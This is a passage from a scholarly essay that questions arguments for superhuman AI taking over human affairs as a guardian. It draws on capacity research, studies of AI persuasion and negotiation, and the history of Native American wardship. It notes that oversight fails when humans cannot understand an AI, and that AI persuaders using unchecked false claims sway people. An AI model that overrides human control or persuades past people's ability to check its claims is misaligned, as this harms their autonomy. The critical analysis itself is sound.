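He also finds that safeguards which normally work separately begin to fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly but still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a superhuman system, explanations, questioning and sanctions all depend on overseers being able to understand what it is doing. Once they can't, adding more safeguards of the same kind helps very little, just as a second adviser hardly helps the café owner if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

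Rost thinks no institutional design can repair two of the failures, which concern legitimacy and domination. On legitimacy, he relies on John Rawls's idea of public reason, that people may exercise political power only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept or reject grounds they cannot understand. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is kept secret from reasoning that is too hard for citizens to follow. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, and the company behind it kept its method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem. But citizens might be unable to follow a superhuman mind's reasoning even if it revealed every step. Better tools for inspecting AI would not help, because the limit would be in the citizens' minds.

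Rost may be too quick to conclude that incomprehensible reasoning rules out public reasons. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it, as with a crossword. A system might find a treaty through reasoning that no human could follow, and then defend it with facts and arguments that citizens could assess. This would work less well for decisions whose merits depend on thousands of small effects, or on a forecast that only the system could make. Citizens would then have to rely on the system's record, which raises the difficulty with Raz's account again. Rost suggests confining such systems to fields where people can judge the results.

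His argument about domination starts from Pettit's requirement that people be able to contest the power over them. When a human institution dominates people, they can try to reform it, narrow its powers or replace its officials. These remedies do not remove the difference in ability between humans and a superhuman system. Humans might have a legal right to overrule the system but be unable to tell when they should, or to make it obey. Several competing systems might restrain one another, but humans would then depend on a balance of power that they did not control and might not understand.

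One could object that Rost's test is unfair because it judges a nonhuman authority by conditions taken from theories about humans governing humans. He replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the demand for accountability. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a superhuman authority. He leaves open whether another theory could justify such an authority, perhaps by replacing people's power to contest its decisions with constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference. Those constraints would have to hold even if the system tried to remove them, and the people relying on them would need a way to know that they held.

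## Whether being outmatched impairs understanding and choice

The argument for takeover assumes that humans cannot manage their own affairs alongside superhuman minds. If the landlord's AI system bargains better than the café owner and she merely pays too much rent as a result, she still has capacity. But if dealing with the system left her unable to understand the lease or weigh its terms, she would fail a functional test.

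Researchers have not yet tested people against a mind that outmatches them as much as the landlord's system outmatches her. The closest evidence comes from capacity tests on hospital patients, surveys about everyday contracts, and experiments with recent AI systems.

### Measuring capacity

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested 249 hospital patients with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and 249 people from the same areas without these illnesses. Each person in the second group matched one patient in age, sex, race, education and occupation.

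Interviewers described an illness and its treatments, asked people to explain them in their own words, and scored their understanding from 0 to 10. They scored reasoning about a choice of treatment from 0 to 14. They also tested appreciation by asking patients whether they accepted their diagnosis and thought treatment might help.

Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of each healthy group would fall below them, because nothing about the treatments determined what score was good enough. They counted a score of 4 or less as impaired understanding and a score of 5 or less as impaired reasoning.

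| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on all measures taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75) | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 48.1% |
| Depression (92) | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 76.1% |
| Heart disease (82) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| Healthy (249) | 2.4% | 2.0% | Not tested | 96.0% |

Healthy people passed largely because of how the cut-offs were chosen. A companion article, *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, set the cut-off two standard deviations below the average score of everyone tested, the same rule as in the example of enhanced people's test scores.

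The research uses these norm-referenced cut-offs, but the law does not. Grisso and Appelbaum warned that a low score is not a finding of legal incompetence, because their cut-offs reflected how rare a score was, not how much ability a treatment decision requires. Group averages are also a poor guide to an individual's abilities. About half of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure. Sugawara, Yasui-Furukori and Sumiyoshi (2019), in *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function*, likewise stress that poorer group scores do not mean that every such patient lacks capacity.

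The results on presentation are more relevant to counterparties. Interviewers first gave people all the information at once, then went through it again one paragraph at a time, checking understanding after each. The healthy people matched to the schizophrenia patients averaged 6.09 the first time and 8.40 the second. The patients averaged 4.74 and 6.18, so after a slower explanation they did about as well as healthy people who had heard everything at once.

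Some of the improvement must have come from hearing the information twice, but the healthy group gained 2.31 points between the two rounds, more than the 1.35-point gap between them and the patients in the first round. Whoever controls the explanation can apparently affect a person's understanding as much as a serious illness does. The landlord's system could use that control to help the café owner understand or to confuse her.

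Healthy people also passed without reasoning very thoroughly. Between 27% and 39% of each healthy group scored zero for seeking further information about the treatments. But nobody in the study tried to sell them anything, so their scores can't show how they would cope with a skilled opponent.

### What people understand of their contracts

Consumers already sign contracts that professionals have written for the other side. *Demo* (2025), which describes a tool for explaining terms of service, cites an experiment in which 86% of users spent less than a minute reading the terms and 93% accepted them, even though they included deliberately unreasonable clauses. This shows inattention more than an inability to understand. The paper also cites an estimate that reading every such policy would take an American internet user 201 hours a year, so skipping them may be sensible.

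Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, and his colleagues showed 668 consumers a credit card contract with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and then asked them eight questions about it. People who said they had read and understood the whole contract still averaged fewer than three correct answers, which makes inattention a weaker explanation here. Sovern reports that 117 people got nothing right, more than the number who got at least half right, and that 96% would have failed with a pass mark of 65%.

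In *What Do Consumers Understand About Predispute Arbitration Agreements?*, Sommers (2024) surveyed 1,071 American adults and found that fewer than 1% understood the full significance of such an agreement, which required knowing whether they could still sue, have a jury, use the public courts and appeal against a legal error. Over 97% had an account with a company that requires arbitration, and most did not know that they had agreed to it.

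None of this amounts to incapacity, because the legal tests allow for an explanation and these surveys recorded what people understood on their own. The surveys cannot show how many would have understood the clause if someone had spent ten minutes explaining it.

People also know more about contracts in general than about arbitration clauses. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lay respondents tried to work out a term that had been hidden from them in each of three contract disputes. They were right 55% of the time, a little over twice the rate expected from guessing. Legal training improved the results.

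Humans wrote the contracts in these surveys, or at least contracts of this kind were common long before AI systems could write them. So the café owner's misunderstanding of a clause in her lease is not, alone, evidence that the landlord's AI system impaired her understanding, because she might have misunderstood a lease from his solicitor just as badly.

### Explanations written by AI

Capacity tests take account of help, so a good AI adviser might make up for the difficulty of a contract. Google researchers tested a modest version of this idea in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 4,563 people with no background in the subject they would read about. Some read an original passage, and others read a version that Google's Gemini model had simplified with the aim of keeping all the information.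 Everyone answered two multiple-choice questions on each passage.

Simplifying the text raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, but only 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original text and about 35% with the simpler one.

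Readers of the simplified text also felt more confident in both law and finance, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. Extra confidence is welcome if people have understood more, but a small gain in understanding may not justify much of it. The café owner could feel ready to sign after reading a clear summary and still be wrong about what happens if she falls behind with the rent.

The trial probably understates what an adviser can do, because it used Gemini 1.5 models, which are now old, and readers could not ask questions. A much smaller study, *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), gave about 25 software practitioners a list of requirements derived from regulations, then added plain-language explanations. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified concerns, such as ambiguities, rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. The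 participants were professionals, and seeing the requirements a second time may have helped. The rise in concerns identified is better evidence than the rise in self-ratings, since explanations that merely reassured people would presumably have led them to identify fewer concerns.

The explanations in both studies were supposed to be faithful. Neither study measured what people would understand if the party explaining the contract also profited from it.

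### Persuasion by AI

Someone can understand a deal and still fail the functional test because she cannot use or weigh what she knows. The strongest evidence on how AI affects people's choices comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

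The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. The AI systems changed opinions more than these debaters did, even though the debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused, in points | How much more the AI caused, in points |
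|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In about eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. With no limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. Limiting it to the debaters' own length and pace, about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half, removed the gap, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

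The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by telling them more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and the number of claims strongly predicted the change in opinion across all the groups. Changing one's mind after hearing more reasons is a normal part of weighing a decision. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI, the most effective persuader in the experiment, still did not support the proposal.

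A less comfortable reading of the same result is that 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may be more than anyone can assess. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). If the café owner believes a false statement about rents on her street, she may reason well from it and still reach the wrong decision. Her ability to weigh information is intact, and courts already deal with false information through the law on misrepresentation.

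The experimenters measured participants' opinions and their ratings of the conversation. To find a loss of capacity, they would have had to ask whether participants could describe the arguments on both sides and explain why they had changed their minds.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Because the experiment involved only small sums for a good cause, it does not show whether the AI could persuade people to give up their savings.

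Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. Most people evidently went back to roughly their earlier views. That is reassuring about their minds, but the café owner would be bound by a ten-year lease even if she stayed persuaded only until she signed it.

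All the conversations were between strangers, by text, and the participants were paid survey takers. Someone selling a family home might be far more careful, but she might also be frightened or exhausted, which could make her easier to persuade.

### Bargaining against stronger models

In a negotiation, unlike an attempt to persuade someone about a public policy, each side wants something from the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, who each had $100 to spend. Its Claude models interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell, then negotiated for them without consulting them again.

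The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Goods changed hands in only one version, in which every agent used Opus. Nobody knew which version that was until they had rated the results.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

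The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

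This result matters for the view that courts should review bargains, because people who don't know that they have lost money are unlikely to sue. It is much less relevant to capacity, since sellers seldom know what a better negotiator would have got for them, and nobody calls them incapable for that. The employees also took no part in the bargaining, so the experiment couldn't show whether a stronger opponent affected their judgment. They were volunteers who worked for the company whose models they were judging, and they were selling things like ping-pong balls.

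In other experiments, AI agents bargained only with each other, and a stronger model did not always get more of the money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, though in the wider comparison of models, ability made more difference to sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, the most capable of three OpenAI models tested as buyers, left more of the gains from the deal to the seller. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3, one of the two strongest buyers, kept 44% to 50% of the gains whether the goods were cheap or expensive.

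*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) is especially relevant to the café owner, whose landlord's system can predict which terms she will give up. The agents in the paper's experiment often had correct information about what the other side valued but made little use of it, and the final price mostly followed the first price mentioned. Understanding an opponent better therefore does not automatically produce a better deal. It might once a firm trains its negotiator to exploit such information, so these results show how particular models behaved and are a poor guide to what a superhuman one could do.

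### Whether relying on AI erodes ability

If people's own abilities declined, that would matter under every view that uses a capacity test, because the café owner could then fall below even a fixed minimum. The decline would probably come from relying on her own adviser, not from dealing with the landlord's system, since people lose practice at what somebody else does for them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when working without it, a fall of about a fifth.

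The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point things out. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. It also had no comparison group of similar doctors who had never used AI.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who had no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had no chatbot. The harm seems to have come from students letting the chatbot do the work, which a designer can prevent.

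Neither study shows anyone losing legal capacity. The doctors remained qualified, and the students were learning something new. A person who became a fifth worse at reading leases could probably still understand one with an explanation. The same effect, repeated over decades and across most of life's decisions, might bring some people close to the legal minimum, but no experiment has lasted nearly long enough to test this.

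### An experiment to separate a bad deal from incapacity

None of this work measured capacity in people who were actually bargaining with an AI system. Researchers could do that by giving the same people standard capacity tests after they had dealt with a human and after they had dealt with an AI. A suitable starting point is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview that grew out of Grisso and Appelbaum's research. It covers all four clinical abilities, and *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* reports almost perfect agreement between the psychiatrists who used it. It would need new questions about contracts, and the experiment might run as follows:

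1. Each participant negotiates two equally complicated deals for real money, one with an experienced human and one with an AI system, in random order.
2. An interviewer who does not know which counterparty they faced asks them to describe the terms, say what these mean for them, compare signing with walking away, and state a choice.
3. The interviewer explains the main terms neutrally and asks again.
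4. An independent valuer judges how good each deal was.

If people got worse terms from the AI but scored equally well in both interviews, they would merely have been outmatched. If they scored worse after dealing with the AI but caught up once the interviewer had explained the terms, then the AI had explained the terms badly or buried them, without harming the participants' ability to decide. Only scores that stayed lower after a neutral explanation would suggest that the encounter had damaged that ability. Some participants should also get the AI's exact terms from a human negotiator, because people might find the contract itself difficult.

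Experts would have to decide in advance what score each deal requires, since a cut-off based on how most people score would repeat the problem with the MacArthur figures. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent* used expert judgment in this way for 37 people with mild to moderate dementia and 15 healthy elderly people. Most of the healthy people got perfect scores. A test of ordinary bargainers would need harder questions, because it could miss a real decline if nearly everyone got perfect scores with both counterparties.

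It would also need many participants. Suppose 2.4% of people failed after dealing with a human, the same percentage that showed impaired understanding in the healthy MacArthur groups, and 4.8% failed after dealing with an AI. Researchers would need about 940 people for each kind of counterparty to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or fewer if the same people dealt with both. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several times that number.

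Ethics committees would not let researchers put participants' homes at risk, so the stakes would have to be much lower than in the café owner's lease. The experiment could also test only the AI systems available at the time. Researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models to see whether participants' scores after a neutral explanation fell as the models improved, or whether only the terms of their deals got worse.

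## What guardianship did to peoples declared incompetent

Even if such an experiment showed that dealing with AI damages people's ability to decide, the takeover view would also depend on the assumption that a guardian who makes better decisions will make them for the ward's benefit. Researchers can hardly test this by putting people under a guardian, but historians have studied the results of several cases in which governments judged a whole people unfit to manage its own affairs and put outsiders in charge.

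### Vitoria's condition

In January 1539 the theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured in Salamanca on whether Spain had any right to rule the peoples it had conquered in America. In *The First Relectio*, an English translation of the lecture, he rejects many of the usual justifications. One was that the Indians had agreed to accept the Spanish king after his men told them he had sent them for the Indians' good. Vitoria answered that fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and that the Spaniards had come armed to a timid crowd that may not have understood the request.

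The last justification he considered was that the Indians were unfit to govern themselves. He did not dare to affirm it, but did not entirely condemn it either. The argument went roughly like this:

1. People who had been among the Indians reported that they had no proper laws, magistrates, literature or craftsmen, and could barely run their own families.
2. If all the adults in a country died and left only children, the Spanish king would be justified in governing the children for as long as they needed it.
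3. If the Indian adults were as dull as the reports claimed, they were in the same position as those children.
4. The king might therefore govern them in their own interests, as an act of charity.

Vitoria added the condition that any such rule must serve the welfare of the Indians and not merely Spanish profit. He thought the danger to the rulers' souls lay in breaking this condition.

Vitoria had reasons to doubt the reports. Earlier in the lecture he had said that the Indians had orderly cities, magistrates and laws, and that many Spanish peasants seemed little different from animals. Wikler made a similar point about average people four centuries later. But Vitoria also suggested that Aristotle's theory of natural slaves might give the argument some support.

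There was nobody to enforce Vitoria's condition that the king rule for the Indians' benefit. The king would have judged his own compliance while collecting their gold. Vitoria did see that Spain could profit without ruling anyone, since the Portuguese traded with similar peoples and left them free. Later admirers could praise him while largely ignoring the condition. The British lawyer Travers Twiss celebrated his defence of the oppressed and, as *Defending Empire* points out, also took a salary to champion Leopold II's occupation of the Congo, a regime notorious for forced labour.

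### The Cherokees as wards

Around 1830 Georgia began to impose its laws on Cherokee territory, and the Cherokee Nation asked the US Supreme Court to stop it. The Court could hear the case only if the Cherokees were a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall instead called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship with the United States to that of a ward with his guardian.

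Nobody had found the Cherokees incapable. Doctrine of Discovery's *The Marshall Trilogy* quotes Marshall's statement that most of the judges accepted them as a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". He compared them to wards because they were weaker and depended on American protection, not because they were less able. The immediate effect was that the Cherokees could not bring their case. By 1886, in *United States v. Kagama*, the Court no longer compared the tribes to wards but called them wards of the nation.

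### How people lost land by being competent

In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into private holdings, a policy called allotment. The head of a family would receive 160 acres, and the Secretary of the Interior would hold the title in trust for 25 years, as the National Park Service's *The Department of Everything Else* explains. During that time the owner could live on the land and farm it but not sell it, and the county could not tax it. The government sold much of the remaining "surplus" land to settlers.

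*Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* puts Indian landholdings at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. EBSCO gives 52 million for 1934. By either figure, Native people lost more than 60% of their land in 47 years. By the usual estimate, about two-thirds of the loss was surplus and other land that tribes gave up, which was unrelated to anyone's competence.

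The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary end the trust early for anyone he considered competent to manage their own affairs. The owner then received a fee patent, which gave them full ownership. Francis Leupp, the commissioner of Indian affairs, described this as freeing people from "the shackles of wardship". *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) reports that the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and that about 10,000 of them were issued without the owner's consent.

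Full ownership made the land taxable, and many owners had little cash. They mortgaged the land to pay the tax and lost it when they could not repay the loan, or the county sold it for unpaid tax. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* notes that some people owed taxes on land they believed was still in trust. In 1908 the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, found that 60% of those who had received fee patents had already lost their land. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, later said in a sworn statement that she had known she would lose hers because she had debts and no money for the taxes.

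From 1915, Secretary of the Interior Franklin Lane sent competency commissions from reservation to reservation to decide which Native Americans were competent to manage their own land. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981) found that the commissioners' general criteria were literacy and self-sufficiency, and that they often ignored both. One commissioner spent 15 to 30 minutes on an ordinary case and required no education. Another case was that of Rush Roberts, a Pawnee chief, to whom a commission issued a patent to his land even though he had said through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want one.

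Lane devised a ceremony for handing over the patents. Each recipient shot an arrow to show that he was leaving Indian life, put his hands on a plough, and took a purse to remind him to save. Before the first ceremony, in South Dakota in 1916, Lane learned that many of the recipients had already agreed to sell their land. He struck out 25 names and gave patents to about 200 other people.

Local superintendents issued far more patents than the better-publicized commissions, 13,545 compared with 1,824 by the end of 1917. Some superintendents were corrupt. At the Otoe Agency, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply for patents, vouched for their competence and charged them for the paperwork.

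Officials disagreed about what showed competence. In 1912 the agent at Crow Creek argued that asking for a fee patent showed incompetence, because the owner would gain only a tax bill. The superintendent of the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho thought that refusing one showed competence. If both were right, only people who did not want a fee patent were competent to receive one.

Leo Sampson and Allen Patawa, of the Umatilla reservation in Oregon, fitted that description. Sampson was an official interpreter and Patawa had one of the best farms on the reservation. They begged Lane not to issue their patents, because they expected to lose the land once they could sell it. Lane replied that the commission had pronounced them competent. The commission may well have been right about their abilities, but their expectation was also sensible, and the policy gave it no weight. Sampson reported that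 his neighbours had concluded it was better to remain classed as incompetent.

In 1917 the Indian Office largely stopped assessing each person's competence. Under a new Declaration of Policy, everyone of half Indian blood or less would receive a fee patent automatically. The Office issued over 17,000 patents in the next few years.

Morris Antelope and several other Coeur d'Alene owners refused the fee patents that would end the federal trust on their land, and they would not pay the taxes. They argued that the government had promised 25 years of trust and could not end it without their consent. The superintendent told them that all the Indians in the United States could meet in council for a year without changing the law. In 1923 a federal appeals court agreed with Antelope in *United States v. Benewah County*.

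The ruling helped very few people, because the Indian Office treated almost anything short of open refusal as consent. Accepting the patent counted as consent, and so did mortgaging the land, even to pay a tax the county had no right to collect. Hattie Clifford, on the Pine Ridge reservation, had signed for her patent only because her neighbours said people who didn't sign would lose their land. Other patents had arrived while their owners were fighting in the First World War. Congress passed Acts in 1927 and 1931 that allowed cancellation, but owners had to apply and provide proof, and only land they still held qualified. The government cancelled about 470 of the 10,000 forced patents.

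### How the Osages lost money by being incompetent

The Osages of Oklahoma had bought their own reservation, so the 1887 Act did not cover them, according to Arizona Courts' *Law and Film*. They agreed to allotment in 1906 but kept the oil and gas under the land as common property, and each member received a share of the income. By the early 1920s one share paid between $8,600 and $13,400 a year, a large income for the time.

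Under a 1912 Act quoted in *Mudd v. Perry*, Oklahoma law determined which Osages were incompetent, and the county courts appointed guardians for them. Congress (1921) then made payment of the oil income depend on a certificate of competency. An adult with a certificate received a full share. An adult with neither a certificate nor a guardian received up to $1,000 a quarter, and the government invested the rest. If an incompetent adult had a guardian, the guardian received the income.

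Under the same statute, ancestry determined who could sell land. A separate Act from the same day set another standard for the Quapaws, who also lived in Oklahoma.

| Rule | Who counted as competent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Policy, 1917 | Anyone of half Indian blood or less; others if officials found them competent | Full title, taxes, freedom to sell |
| Osage land, 1921 | Adults of less than half Indian blood | Freedom to sell |
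| Osage oil income, 1921 | Adults with a certificate | Full payment |
| Quapaw land, 1921 | Owners "as competent as the average white man" in business | The Secretary could allow sales |

Someone of exactly half Indian blood was competent under the 1917 policy but still restricted under the Osage rule. The Quapaw rule used a standard based on white men. Presumably about half of white men also fell short of that standard, but they kept control of their land.

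In 1924 Gertrude Bonnin, Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen reported on Oklahoma guardianships for the Indian Rights Association, a reform group. They described the case of Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half Osage shares from her husband, worth at least $15,000 a year. Her guardian told her she had no money and gave her a dollar or two at a time, which he called personal loans. He took her car and furniture, including the stove, and advertised in the newspaper that nobody should give her credit. Her baby fell ill, went without proper food and medical care, and died.

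Her guardian was unusually cruel, but guardians in general had opportunities to steal. Guardians who were shopkeepers sold their wards goods at three or four times the normal price, and those who were bankers lent them money at extremely high interest rates. A government study estimated that about 600 guardians had taken $8 million from their wards by the end of 1924. The Interior Department brought 25 lawsuits that year, and every defendant settled out of court to avoid prosecution. The journalist Dennis McAuliffe later reported that the tribe's attorney, who decided which Osages received certificates, was also guardian to four members of the tribe.

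In 1925 Congress required the Secretary's approval before a court could appoint a guardian for most restricted Osages, and guardians had to submit yearly accounts. Congress also let the federal agency pay medical bills from the wards' savings. Over the next five years, just over a thousand people paid more than $2.3 million for medical care, and the agency did not review the charges.

### Why opposite findings led to loss

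Buyers, lenders and tax collectors could get at a Native owner's land once she was found competent, and guardians, shopkeepers and doctors got access to her income if she was found incompetent. Neither finding required anyone to follow her wishes. Many Native owners wanted to stay on their land and have the law keep others from taxing or buying it. In 1931 Nez Perce leaders called this protection a property right for which their people had given up land and independence.

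So the history doesn't count against every form of protection. The trust limited what owners could do, but it left them farming their own land, and many fought to keep the trust. An Osage guardian, by contrast, took over the owner's money. But the trust had serious faults too. In a class action settled for $3.4 billion in 2009, Native landowners accused the government of failing for generations to account for money it held for them.

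### What carries over to AI

The false claims made about the Osages don't prove that a claim about superhuman minds would be false. Ancestry doesn't show whether someone understands a mortgage, and a 15-minute hearing shows very little more. Most of those who made or encouraged the findings about ability wanted the land, or wanted to stop paying for its supervision. An AI system's superiority, by contrast, could be real, and people could confirm parts of it by testing. The system might also have no use for land and, unlike Oklahoma's judges, no need to please local voters.

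Guardians who really were more capable would not have protected the Osages. Many of their guardians were lawyers, bankers and businessmen who probably did understand Oklahoma's courts and banks better than some of their wards, and this made stealing easier. Dahl requires guardians to be virtuous as well as knowledgeable, but even an honest guardian would have had the unchecked power that Pettit objects to. A company that declared the café owner incapable and also sold AI guardianship would deserve the same suspicion as a banker who petitioned to become an Osage's guardian. A finding of incapacity would be more believable if the company lost a customer by making it.

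People under guardianship also found it hard to contest a finding of incompetence. Antelope and his neighbours needed seven years, and eventually needed the federal government to sue two Idaho counties for them. One government lawyer opposed the appeal because their reading of the law would "subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian". Osage wards had even fewer means of contesting a finding. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In Trust Episode 4*, the official records of one set of guardianships are still sealed, and much of what is known comes from a man who paid for a private audit of his own accounts and went to court over them.

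Getting control back was harder still. The government had issued patents in bulk, but it cancelled them one at a time, and owners had to prove they had objected. Under a later Act of Congress, an Osage homestead stayed exempt from tax until 1959 only if its owner had no certificate of competency, so an owner who was freed from supervision could become liable for tax. If courts ever put people under an AI guardian, its authority could lapse after a year or two unless someone independent proved that it was still needed. The ward would then have nothing to prove, but would not get back whatever the guardian had already lost or spent. In 1934 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache council asked the government to survey people's losses from the forced patents and pay for them, and the commissioner replied that the cost would be very great.

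The comparison is too hopeful in one way. People who were not wards corrected the earlier systems, when a new Secretary abolished the competency commissions in 1920 and Congress reformed the Osage system in 1925. Krook's imagined future would have no one outside guardianship to make such corrections.

### Reading treaties in the weaker side's favour

American courts also developed a way to protect tribes without putting anyone in charge of them. When a treaty is unclear, judges resolve the doubt in the tribe's favour and read the words as its members would have understood them.

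An early example is Chief Justice Marshall's reasoning in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), a year after he compared the tribes to wards. Georgia had sentenced a missionary from Vermont to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. A treaty of 1785 gave Congress the right to regulate trade with the Cherokees and to manage "all their affairs". Read literally, those words gave Congress power over everything. Marshall held that they covered only trade, because the Cherokees could not have supposed that a clause about commerce surrendered their self-government.

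In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899) the Court justified the rule by noting that the United States had skilled negotiators, wrote the treaties in its own language and employed the interpreters. The café owner could make nearly the same complaint about her landlord's AI system. The rule is based on the gap between the parties and requires no finding about the weaker one's intelligence. The tribe remains a party and can enforce the agreement, whereas someone who claims unconscionability usually asks a court to set the bargain aside.

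The rule can have large effects. In treaties of the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State kept the right to fish "in common with" settlers. The state later argued that this gave them only the same chance to fish as anyone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the available catch, because they would not have given up so much land for the right to compete with everyone else. The rule also helped the owners who resisted fee patents. In *Choate v. Trapp* (1912) the Court relied on it to protect about 8,000 Choctaws and Chickasaws from state taxes, and government lawyers later used that decision to argue for the Coeur d'Alene owners.

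Courts in many countries already read an unclear standard term against the firm that wrote it. A superhuman drafter could avoid this by never writing an unclear term. The treaty rule goes further if judges apply its test of natural understanding to the whole lease. If forty clauses interacted to produce an effect that no ordinary tenant would have expected, the landlord could not rely on it. Judges would only have to work out what a tenant would have taken the lease to mean, so they would not need to match the system that wrote it or hire another to explain it. Landlords would lose some useful but complicated terms, and would have a reason to explain the others before anyone signed.

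The rule works only if the stronger side obeys it. The Cherokees won the argument in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but six years later federal troops drove them west, and thousands died. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty, even one that required the tribe's consent to any further sale of its land.
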